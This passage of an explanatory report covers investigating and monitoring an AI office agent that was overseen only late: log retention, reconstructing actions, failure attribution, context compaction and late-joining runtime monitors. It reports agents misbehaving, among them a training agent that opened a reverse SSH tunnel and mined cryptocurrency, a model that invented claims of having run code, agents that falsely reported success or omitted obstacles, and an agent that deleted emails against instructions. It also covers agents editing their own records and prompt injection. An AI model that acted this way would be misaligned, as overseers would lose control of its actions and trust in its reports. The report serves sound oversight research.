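| List of helpers | Which helpers the agent started, for what task and when | 60 minutes in OpenClaw, sometimes less | The agent, or anyone with access to its folder |
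| Runtime logs | When tool calls began and ended, which tools the model had | 24 hours, though the studied version of OpenClaw deletes old files only at start-up or after a settings change | The agent, or anyone with access to the machine |
| Records of scheduled jobs | What the agent did without a fresh request | In newer versions of OpenClaw, 24 hours for a separate session and 7 days for the run history | The agent, or anyone with access to its folder |
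| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, some reasoning | 30 days in Claude Code; in newer versions of OpenClaw, 30 inactive days before archiving | The agent, or anyone with access to its folder |
| Notes and other persistent memory | What the agent has stored | Until the next edit | The agent in its normal work, its owner, and indirectly anyone whose text it copied |
| Configuration and its old copies | Model, permissions and channels | Until somebody deletes or replaces them | The agent or its owner |
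| Model provider's records | Requests, replies, usage and charges | For Claude Code, from no storage to 5 years, depending on the account | The provider |
| Mail, cloud and firewall logs | Messages opened, files accessed, outgoing connections | Depends on the service and the contract | The service's operator, or an administrator, which might include the agent |
| Bank records | Payments, with dates and recipients | Usually years | The bank |

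The last column matters because an OpenClaw agent can normally edit the folder that holds its own records. It deletes one of its set-up files after the first start, for example. Unless the owner has confined it to a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment with restricted access, the agent or an attacker steering it could have changed any of the local traces. An investigator cannot tell from the local files alone whether they are intact.

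On day nine, the office company should copy the working memory and the list of helpers within minutes, then the logs, transcripts and notes. Meanwhile, someone else can ask the mail and model providers to preserve their records. Those records last longer than the local ones, but the providers' deletion deadlines still apply while a request is pending.

### Records outside the agent's reach

Records on other companies' machines are stronger evidence mainly because the agent normally cannot edit them. The office agent can rewrite its notes or delete a message from its mailbox, but it cannot change the bank's ledger. Another reason is that ordinary software writes these records the same way each time, whereas a model decides what goes into an agent's notes.

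*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave from their design to their use, notes that a third party may still hold data on users' behaviour after another party has deleted them. It also notes that model providers typically keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence when investigators cannot reach the model. The office company could tell from an unexpected jump in charges on the fourth night that its agent was busy then, even if every local file were gone.

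But outside records usually cover less. A bank statement shows that €1,900 left the account and where it went, but not which email led the agent to send it. In the AutoGen study, a recording of network traffic showed connections to OpenAI, but encryption hid the messages.

The model provider could in principle have the most complete records, because it receives the whole context window at each step, which OpenClaw does not keep. Whether those records still exist depends on the account. For Claude Code, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists 30 days of storage for standard business accounts, and for personal accounts five years if the user lets Anthropic use the data to improve its models and 30 days otherwise. An enterprise customer can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing after it returns the response, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. This protects the customer's privacy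 but removes what might have been the best record of an unwatched run. Where a provider does keep the data, the customer may need its help to see them.

### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

An outside record can also show that something needs investigating. *Let It Flow* describes such a case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where developers were training ROME, a model built to work as an agent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During these attempts, ROME called tools and ran code on Alibaba's servers.

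According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team first noticed a problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Something on the servers was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network control or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

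The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the calls that had produced the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to an outside address, an outgoing connection that lets a remote computer reach back into the machine despite filters on incoming traffic. The agent had also used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and none of its tasks had included instructions to do either.

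The firewall alone could show that the servers were misbehaving, but not that an agent was responsible. The model's logs contained the decisive calls, but the training curves had given the team no reason to look for them. Without those calls, matching times would have been weak evidence, because an agent in training runs code very often. Comparing times also requires the clocks to agree, so Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to record how far each machine's clock has drifted.

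### The missing mail logs of 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what happens when the outside record does not exist. The board, a US government body that examined major cyber incidents, found that a hacking group linked to China had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, using login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key. No AI agent took part, but the victims had the same problem as a monitor that arrives late. Someone had been active in their systems for weeks, and they wanted to know what the intruder had read.

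The State Department was the first to notice. It had paid for a premium licence that gave it a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written their own alarm rule for unusual entries. In mid-June the rule raised several alerts. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and reported the matter to Microsoft. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the department. Investigators later found one more compromised State account by analysing a server the attackers had rented.

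The US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated part of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. But few if any of the other victims had bought it. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim, and switched on the advanced logging there. The log recorded events only from then on, and Microsoft could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence.

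Microsoft did pass on parts of other logs. It had initially told Commerce that the attackers took data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that they had first got in on 6 June. The department still could not make a complete assessment. British victims also lacked the detailed log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty checking what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

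Microsoft's own records didn't go back far enough either. The board heard that the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the attack, including how the group had obtained the key. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating them and had no log that showed the theft.

Buying the detailed log would not have been enough, since the board heard that few organisations analysed it closely. But a customer with the log could at least have gone back to it in July. If the office company turns on such logging at step 4,000, it will see every message the agent opens from then on, but it will not learn which ones the agent opened in the first nine days.

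## How reliable is an account of what the agent did earlier?

Logs record separate events, and somebody still has to turn them into an account of what happened. Nine days of an office agent's work would take a person a long time to read, so the company might give the job to a language model or ask the agent itself. Either way, the answer will be fluent, and the company will have to work out how much of it is based on records.

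### Right answers without evidence

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stick to the evidence when they reconstruct an agent's actions. It used saved runs from a simulated bank, where agents read bills and messages and sent payments. The instructions told each agent to explain every action before taking it and to list the inputs it relied on by short labels such as "in-3".

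The researchers took 64 cases from these runs, each concerning one action and one value in it, such as the recipient's account number. They gave the evidence to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked whether the value appeared in the user's own request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. A program computed the correct answers from the full logs. The researchers then withheld parts of the evidence, so that for some questions the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

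In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained an account number, sent money to that account, and cited "in-3" as its basis. One version of the evidence given to the readers included a table showing which record each label stood for, and "in-3" was the bill. The other version had no table. Sonnet answered for both versions that the agent had cited the bill.

This answer is a guess unless the reader has the table, because nothing else in the evidence rules out that "in-3" stood for some other input. The guess happened to be correct. In 28 of the 64 cases, the readers could not settle the citation question without the table. Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of those 28. Of these claims, 22 happened to be right, but an investigator with the same evidence could not have told which four were wrong. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which only 12 were right.

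The office company could easily have this problem. Suppose the false account number appears in both a stranger's email and a message a colleague forwarded. If the agent's log cites "in-3" and nobody kept the table, a model will probably name one of the two as the source, and the company may blame the wrong person.

Asking a second model does not solve this. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right. They had presumably made the same plausible inference, so their agreement added no evidence.

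With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21, so both made mistakes even when they had all the information they needed. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered every citation question correctly and identified when the evidence was insufficient. An investigator should use a program for questions this mechanical and keep the model for questions that need interpretation.

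The agents' own explanations also led the readers to make unsupported claims. In an earlier round, neither reader made unsupported claims about citations when it had only the tool log. When the researchers added the agent's explanation and the labels it cited, Luna made 27 such claims and Sonnet 28 in the 64 cases. Part of this increase was unavoidable, since a tool log alone contains no citations to misread. But the explanations also didn't help the readers identify where the value had appeared earlier, which they could answer from the log. Luna's score on that question fell from 60 to 55, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

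The cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the tables on purpose, so their figures do not show how often real logs lack such tables. OpenClaw's shared identifiers for tool calls and results preserve at least part of the link. Even a well-supported citation shows only what the agent cited, which may not be what led it to act.

### Finding the step that went wrong

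After a failure, an overseer usually wants to know which step caused it. Researchers call finding that step *failure attribution*. They usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have let the run succeed. If the office agent pays a thief at step 4,003 because it copied a false account number on the second day, the decisive error is the copying.

Models used to be very bad at finding the step that caused a failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible step. The best method originally tested on it found that step in 14.2% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.9% to 52.7% on the same benchmark, depending on the model. Its method first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came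 from and what it affected, and has a model choose the responsible one.

In one of their examples, a multi-agent system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another left out the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. The retrieved table contained the film, so the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

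Later steps often look worse than the original mistake, which makes the mistake harder to find. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one wrong click took a browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent then spent many steps trying and failing to recover. A method that scores each step separately would tend to pick one of those later steps. The paper's method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on. With a small open model, it finds the original mistake in 47.6% of cases on one part of Who&When and 34.5% on the other.

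DeFA does much better on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, scoring 76.3% to 80.3%. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error, so each run has a known error to find. Real failures are often messier. DeFA also does worse on long runs, finding the right step only 17.2% of the time on the longest runs in the original benchmark. Those runs have 33 to 130 steps, far fewer than the 4,000 steps the office agent has run.

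Some of the scores also reflect how people labelled the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for an action that made success impossible. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label goes on the point where it gave up. A rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Several published systems clearly beat this rule on other data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem on another benchmark. A classifier that reads one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 there, but only because it does better on inserted errors, and it does worse on natural ones.

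So if the office agent failed by never paying a supplier, there may be no wrong step to find, but a model asked to name one will probably name one anyway.

Replay also casts doubt on the steps that judges pick as the point of failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares 162 of these steps with estimates of how likely the run still was to succeed, made by re-running the agent from successive points. At 107 of the steps, the estimated chance of success did not fall. The judges tended to mark the place where the agent stated a wrong idea or acted on it, but the run had usually gone wrong earlier.

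Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can never separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue. The office company could restore its agent to the moment before the payment twice, once with the fraudulent email in the context window and once without it. If the agent pays the thief both times, the email's presence in the window does not drive the payment, though the email may have corrupted the notes earlier. To measure the email's whole effect, the company would need a saved state from before the agent first read it, which a late monitor seldom has.

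Restoring a state correctly is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states. An investigator who only checked that the copies agreed with each other would have missed the error. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it does not show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

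A judge may also do better if it can run code itself. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best model judge could run code and tests in a sandbox. Its agreement with human reviewers on who was at fault in software tasks was 0.833, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.929. Not every model benefited from sandbox access.

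### What the agent can still know

If the manager instead asks the agent where it got the account number, the model can answer only from the text in its context window and any notes or files it reopens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything compaction discards does not reach the model later in the session.

An agent can lose important instructions when its context is compacted into a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. They based the test on a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted emails against its owner's instructions. In 100 sessions, the test agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30,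 the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping an instruction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and agent logs, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the text in various ways, and checked whether the instructions survived. On average, only 17% did. Two cruder methods that do not use a large language model to summarise kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

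That average is probably too pessimistic for the best current models at ordinary coding work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction preserved 81% of 269 user constraints. The losses were uneven, though:

| Type of constraint | Share lost in compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
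| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An overseer who arrives late will mostly ask about the last two. The losses also accumulate, because each new summary builds on an earlier one that may already lack a rule. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7.

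Neither study asked the agents afterwards whether they had followed their instructions. But an agent that has lost an instruction cannot check its actions against that instruction, so it may say in good faith that it did everything it was told. Both studies measured the loss of instructions, and the loss of facts about past actions may follow a different pattern. A coding agent can reopen its files to see what it built, but an office agent would find it harder to reconstruct which web pages it had read.

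Wang and colleagues largely prevented the loss of instructions in their tests by having a small model keep a separate list of the user's constraints, which preserved over 90% of them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another option, which is to replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the context window unchanged. In one software benchmark, this worked as well as summaries and cost less. But it removes the text that shows what the agent read. The full text may survive in a transcript on disk, which an overseer should read before asking the agent.

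Persistent memory has a related problem. When a harness merges past conversations into short notes, a note may keep a claim but lose the limits that came with its source. "The supplier's account number is ..." looks the same whether the manager typed it or a stranger emailed it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations containing the same claim, which came from the user in one conversation and from a source that could not authorise the agent to act on it in the other. They then turned the conversations into notes using seven methods for writing memories, each with seven models.

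In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source had. In the remaining combination, the notes kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the limits disappeared in 17.8% of the unauthorised cases, but that average includes the 74% of cases in which the claim never reached the notes. Among the claims that did, about two-thirds lost their limits.

When the researchers gave models notes without any source information, the models took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, labelling each note with its permitted uses cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and left success on legitimate tasks almost unchanged. But the harness has to add the label while the source is still available. An overseer who finds an unlabelled note on day nine can only try to trace it through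 transcripts and mail.

Ordinary code can lose this information too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that rebuilt the details of each merged note from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of past experiences that supported the note. The content of notes can also get worse as models keep rewriting it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles perfectly without memory, but its accuracy dropped after it began using notes that it had repeatedly updated from correct solutions. If the office manager asks where a number came from and the agent replies "from my notes", the agent may have no way of knowing more than that.

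### Do agents report truthfully?

An agent that has the relevant facts may still report them wrongly. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model often claimed to have run code that it could not run, and in one case said it had used its own laptop. When users questioned such claims, it tended to defend them with further inventions. One explanation Transluce considered is that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it could not see how it had reached an answer when users asked. The model is long out of date, but a newer one can also lack the information it needs to answer such questions if its harness discards text.

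OpenAI later tried to train for honest reports directly. In work published in December 2025, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate "confession" after each answer, listing its instructions and saying whether it had followed them. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is encouraging, but the model wrote each confession immediately after the work, when the relevant text was still in its context window. An overseer who asks on day nine about day two has less reason to trust the answer, because that text may no longer be there.

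An agent that behaves better may not report its work more fully. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Whether an agent mentions a problem therefore depends partly on the instructions its harness gives it, and an overseer may not know which instructions applied before monitoring began.

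Agents also report success when they have failed. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which an agent said it had completed a task but the state of the system showed otherwise. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a failed run could end with the same polite message as a successful one. Mistral-24B, which they used to judge the transcripts, labeled 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts were nearly useless. The final state of the database showed which runs had failed.

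A model may also be a poor critic of its own past work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared to come from elsewhere. The claims came from maths and logic problems, so the result may not carry over to office work. Still, an overseer who wants a model's opinion of an earlier step would probably do better to show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, presented as somebody else's work, than to ask the agent that did it.

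### Using the agent's account as a lead

Once the investigator has copied the files, the agent's account can still save hours by showing where to look. Specific questions work best because the investigator can check the answers. For example, "Which email did you take this account number from?" is better than "Did anything go wrong?", which invites a general reassurance.

The office company might check its agent's statements like this:

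| The agent's statement | Records to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid three invoices on Tuesday." | Bank statement | Confirmed or refuted |
| "I took the account number from an email on day two." | Mail server, session transcript | Refuted if no such email exists. Supported if the transcript shows the agent reading the email and then writing the number down, and no earlier record contains the number. Not established if the email exists but the transcript is missing |
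| "I never opened the personnel folder." | File server's access log | Confirmed or refuted if the log covers all nine days; otherwise not established unless another record shows that the agent opened it |
| "I paid because the invoice looked routine." | None that could settle it | Not established |

The transcript can only support a statement, not confirm it, because the agent could have edited the file.

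An admission is usually more useful than a denial because it points to an event that should have left traces, though the company should look for those traces before believing it. The value of a denial depends on what the agent still knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance the agent mailed out the personnel folder, that it would admit this 60% of the time if it had, and that it would never confess if it hadn't. A denial then lowers the probability to about 0.8%. But if compaction has removed every trace of the event from what the agent can read, it will deny the act whether or not it happened, and the probability stays at 2%.

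The person or model writing the final account needs to be free to answer "not established", but permission alone is not enough. The readers in the study by Yun and colleagues had that option, and Sonnet took it in only 2 of the 28 cases that called for it. The company can require the writer to cite the record that supports each finding, and have a program check that the record exists, predates the action and contains the value in question. A finding that fails the check goes into the account as "not established", however plausible it is.

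The company should also note which records it had when it reached each verdict. A question left open on day nine may be answerable on day twelve if the mail provider has since supplied a missing log. Sonnet gave the same answer about the bill, word for word, with and without the table, so a later reader could tell which version to rely on only from a note of what Sonnet had been given.

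## Which rules can be enforced without having seen the beginning?

While investigators work out what happened in the first nine days, the office agent keeps making tool calls, and the monitor has to allow or block each one. A late monitor can enforce some rules perfectly, but it can enforce others only if somebody supplies the missing history.

### How much of the past a rule needs

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "never delete a backup" without knowing the agent's history. It checks only the action the agent is about to take, so joining at step 4,000 works as well as joining at step 1. It does have to recognise a backup, though. If the agent renamed one before the monitor joined, a monitor that identifies backups by file name will let the agent delete it.

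Other rules depend on a recent stretch of the run. Suppose the office agent has written a script that prepares payment files, and the company lets it use the script only if the tests have passed since the last edit. Only the latest edit and the latest passed test matter. The stretch can also be a period of time. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote three time-based rules. An agent may export data only if someone consented in the past 24 hours, may operate a device at most twice in 6 hours, and may run a command only with an authorisation less than 8 hours old. They tested the rules on logs they had written for the purpose, and the same action passed or failed depending only on the time elapsed. Within a day of joining, a late monitor has seen everything these rules require.

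The remaining rules depend on the whole run, because they concern how much the agent has spent in total, what data it has read, or whether anyone has ever approved an action. The office company's limit of €10,000 a month is easier for a late monitor to enforce than a limit on total spending, because the count restarts on the first of each month. Without a bank statement, the monitor's spending total is incomplete for a month at most.

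| Past needed | Example | What a late monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never delete a backup | Enforce the rule immediately |
| A recent stretch of events | Use the script only if tests have passed since the last edit | Enforce the rule after it sees an edit or a passed test |
| A recent period | Export data only with consent from the past 24 hours | Enforce the rule fully after 24 hours |
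| The whole run | Spend at most €50,000 in total | Enforce the rule only if it gets the earlier total |
| The whole run | Send nothing outside after reading both private data and untrusted content | Catch some violations, but never clear the agent |
| The whole run | Delete a customer's record only if the manager has approved it | Ask the manager again |

Kekatos and colleagues also treat separately rules about the meaning of text, such as a ban on misleading emails. A monitor that checks only the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their order cannot enforce these rules, even if it watches from the beginning.

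### Automata that halt a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before it breaks a rule. Each rule is written as a *security automaton*. The automaton's states summarise the parts of the past that are relevant to the rule, and each state lists the permitted steps and the state each one leads to. If the program attempts a step that is not on the current state's list, the monitor halts it.

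One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it permits every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. It then stays in that state and permits everything except sending a message.

This method works only for rules that forbid something, and only if a violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot force the delivery, because the seller can remain idle. Halting the whole program is also drastic. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can instead suppress a single action, or insert extra ones, and let the program continue. For an AI agent, such a monitor could refuse one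 tool call without ending the run.

Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. Covering them all is harder for a monitor that arrives late. If the office agent set up automatic mail forwarding on day three, private mail can leave the company without any new tool call for the monitor to block.

Schneider's automaton starts together with the program, so its first state is known. Recent monitors for AI agents are built on the same assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns rules about tool calls into automata and defines a session as starting with an empty history and counters at their initial values. If the monitor is attached at step 4,000, the company has to choose the starting state. It can at least choose separately for each rule,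 because Schneider shows that several automata can run side by side, with the monitor stepping in as soon as any one of them rejects a step.

### Four possible starting states

The office company wants to protect itself against *prompt injection*, in which text planted in an email or a web page makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. An agent that has read such text and holds private data might send the data to the attacker. The company therefore forbids the agent to send messages to outsiders once it has read, during a run, both private data (the personnel and payroll folders) and untrusted content (anything an outsider wrote).

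The automaton for this rule has four states: "neither", "private only", "untrusted only" and "both". It permits outside messages in every state except "both". A monitor that joins at step 4,000 does not know which state the run is in, so it keeps a list of possible states, as an observer of a finite-state machine does. This is how the list changes over six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Possible states afterwards | Has the agent broken the rule? |
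|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4,000 | Unknown | Neither, private only, untrusted only, both | Unknown |
| 4,000 | Renames an invoice file | Neither, private only, untrusted only, both | Unknown |
| 4,001 | Reads an email from a stranger | Untrusted only, both | Unknown |
| 4,002 | Mails a supplier | Untrusted only, both | Unknown: yes if the state was "both" |
| 4,003 | Pays the supplier | Untrusted only, both | Unknown |
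| 4,004 | Opens the personnel folder | Both | Unknown |
| 4,005 | Tries to mail the supplier again | Both | Yes, if the message goes out |

At step 4,005 the monitor can be certain, because it has itself seen the agent read both kinds of material. If the agent had never opened the personnel folder after the monitor joined, the monitor would have remained unsure about every outside message.

However long the monitor watches, it can never rule out that the agent has read both private data and untrusted content. Once the agent has read either kind, that stays true, so a run in the "both" state remains there whatever the agent does next. Further watching can remove the other three states from the list of possible states, but never "both".

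The rule about the script works differently. It has two states, "tested" and "untested". From either state, an edit leads to "untested" and a passed test leads to "tested". Once the agent edits the script or passes the tests, the monitor has as much information as if it had been there from the beginning. If the agent does neither, the company can run the tests itself.

Schneider's definition allows an automaton to start in several states, and the automaton rejects a run only when no possible state is left. If it starts in all four states, it accepts the message to the supplier at step 4,002 and deletes "both" from its list, since "both" does not permit messages. This does no harm if the company only wants to catch violations it can be sure of. But if someone reads the list as a description of the agent, it appears to show that the agent has never opened the personnel folder, when the only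 evidence for this is that the agent sent an email. The table therefore keeps "both" on the list after step 4,002.

### Innocent, guilty or reconstructed

A monitor that has to allow or block a message cannot return "unknown", so the company has to decide how the monitor treats the part of the run it didn't see. The company can assume that part was harmless and start the monitor in the "neither" state, assume the worst and start it in "both", or reconstruct the state from logs.

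Suppose a large company connects monitors to 100 agents in the middle of their runs. Sixty of the agents have already read both kinds of material and forty have not. Each then tries to send one outside message before it reads anything else. The logs prove that 50 of the 60 have read both, but that only 10 of the 40 have not. This leaves 40 agents undecided, 10 that have read both and 30 that have not.

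| Starting assumption | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 60 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 40 |
| Logs, and innocent where the logs are inconclusive | 10 | 0 |
| Logs, and worst case where the logs are inconclusive | 0 | 30 |

Logs help a great deal here, but the company still needs a default for agents whose logs are inconclusive. Logs can more easily show that an agent broke a rule than that it didn't, since only a log with no gaps can prove that something never happened. For this rule, one complete log is enough to rule out a violation. If the file server recorded every access and the agent never opened a private folder, it doesn't matter how much untrusted mail the agent read.

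The innocent assumption makes the monitor miss violations mainly early on. Once the monitor has seen the agent read both kinds of material, its recorded state is "both" and it misses nothing further. This may take an hour for an agent that handles mail and personnel files every day. But such an agent had almost certainly read both kinds long before the monitor joined, so the worst-case assumption would have been correct and caused no false alarms. The choice between the two assumptions matters most for agents that rarely read one of the two kinds of material.

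A monitor that assumes an empty history will be lenient on some rules and strict on others. It is lenient on rules about spending and data already read, because the agent's past can only count against it there. It is strict on rules that require approval, because it ignores any approvals the agent already has. For example, it will refuse to let the agent delete a record even if the manager approved the deletion on day two, before the monitor arrived.

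Being too strict about approvals is usually easy to correct, because the manager can approve the deletion again. The same goes for checks on files. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving software in which one step estimates how the camera moved and a later step uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rule requires something to validate the estimate before the later step uses it. A late monitor may not know whether that happened, but the company can validate the estimate now. But no later event can undo a payment or an agent's reading of the personnel folder.

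Li and colleagues also show how well rules about earlier events can work when the record has no gaps. On 152 labelled runs, their monitor caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. They assume that a trusted program records every tool call, but the office company has no such record for the first nine days.

### Adding a rule in the middle of a run

A new rule can leave even a monitor that watched from the first step without the history it needs. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, work out when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only what it has in memory. (This is Joshua Schneider, not the Schneider of the automata.)

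An alternative is to replay the saved log under the new rule. The log must go back far enough, and a long run can require reprocessing many events.

A *treelike* monitor, the kind that most practical tools use, splits a rule into parts and keeps a small amount of information about each one. For the office company's rule on outside messages, it would record whether the run has read private data and, separately, whether it has read untrusted content. When the rule changes, the monitor needs a starting state for the new rule that will give the same verdicts from then on as if the new rule had applied since the first step.

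Hublet and colleagues prove that a monitor can switch to a new rule exactly when the new rule always treats two histories the same if they leave the old monitor with equivalent information. Otherwise, no single starting state would be correct for both histories.

In the main example, a public registry must notify people within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens the deadline to 15 days. The monitor already tracks how long each notification has been outstanding, so it can keep its state and apply the shorter limit. Extending the deadline from 15 days to 30 may fail, because a monitor for the shorter deadline only has to record that a notification has been outstanding for more than 15 days, and may not have stored whether it has been 16 days or 29.

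Another rule change fails even though the old and new rules both have 30-day deadlines. The new rule requires each notification to be followed by another within 30 days. Suppose one registry sent a notification on day 0 and then did nothing for 30 days, while a second did nothing at all. Neither processed any data, so the old monitor holds the same information about both, but on day 31 only the first breaks the new rule.

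What the monitor stores can depend on how the old rule was phrased, even when two phrasings mean the same thing and give identical verdicts. If the rule refers to "has read private data, or has read untrusted content", a treelike monitor keeps a separate note for each part, and the company can later switch to a rule about private data alone. If it refers to "has read something that is private or untrusted", the monitor may keep only one note, in which case the company cannot make that switch.

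Late monitoring is the extreme case of a rule change. Hublet and colleagues consider a change from a rule that is always true, which gives the monitor no reason to store anything. A monitor that starts late has also stored nothing, so for any rule that actually depends on the past, the company has to replay a log or rely on one of the starting assumptions.

A computer can always decide whether a change between two rules in their logic is possible, but for long rules the calculation can be impractically slow, especially if the rules contain time limits. Their proof shows that a correct starting state exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. For rules as short as the office company's, an engineer could work it out by hand.

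### What happens when the record has no approvals

Kekatos and colleagues provide the best available figures on how such rules perform when the record is poor. They replayed recorded agent runs from public security tests through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against formal rules. Five general rules each required earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

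On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, or 70.1%. In about half of the successful attacks, a rule fired early enough to prevent the final harmful step. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs, or 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are good enough to choose runs for a person to review, but not to block actions automatically.

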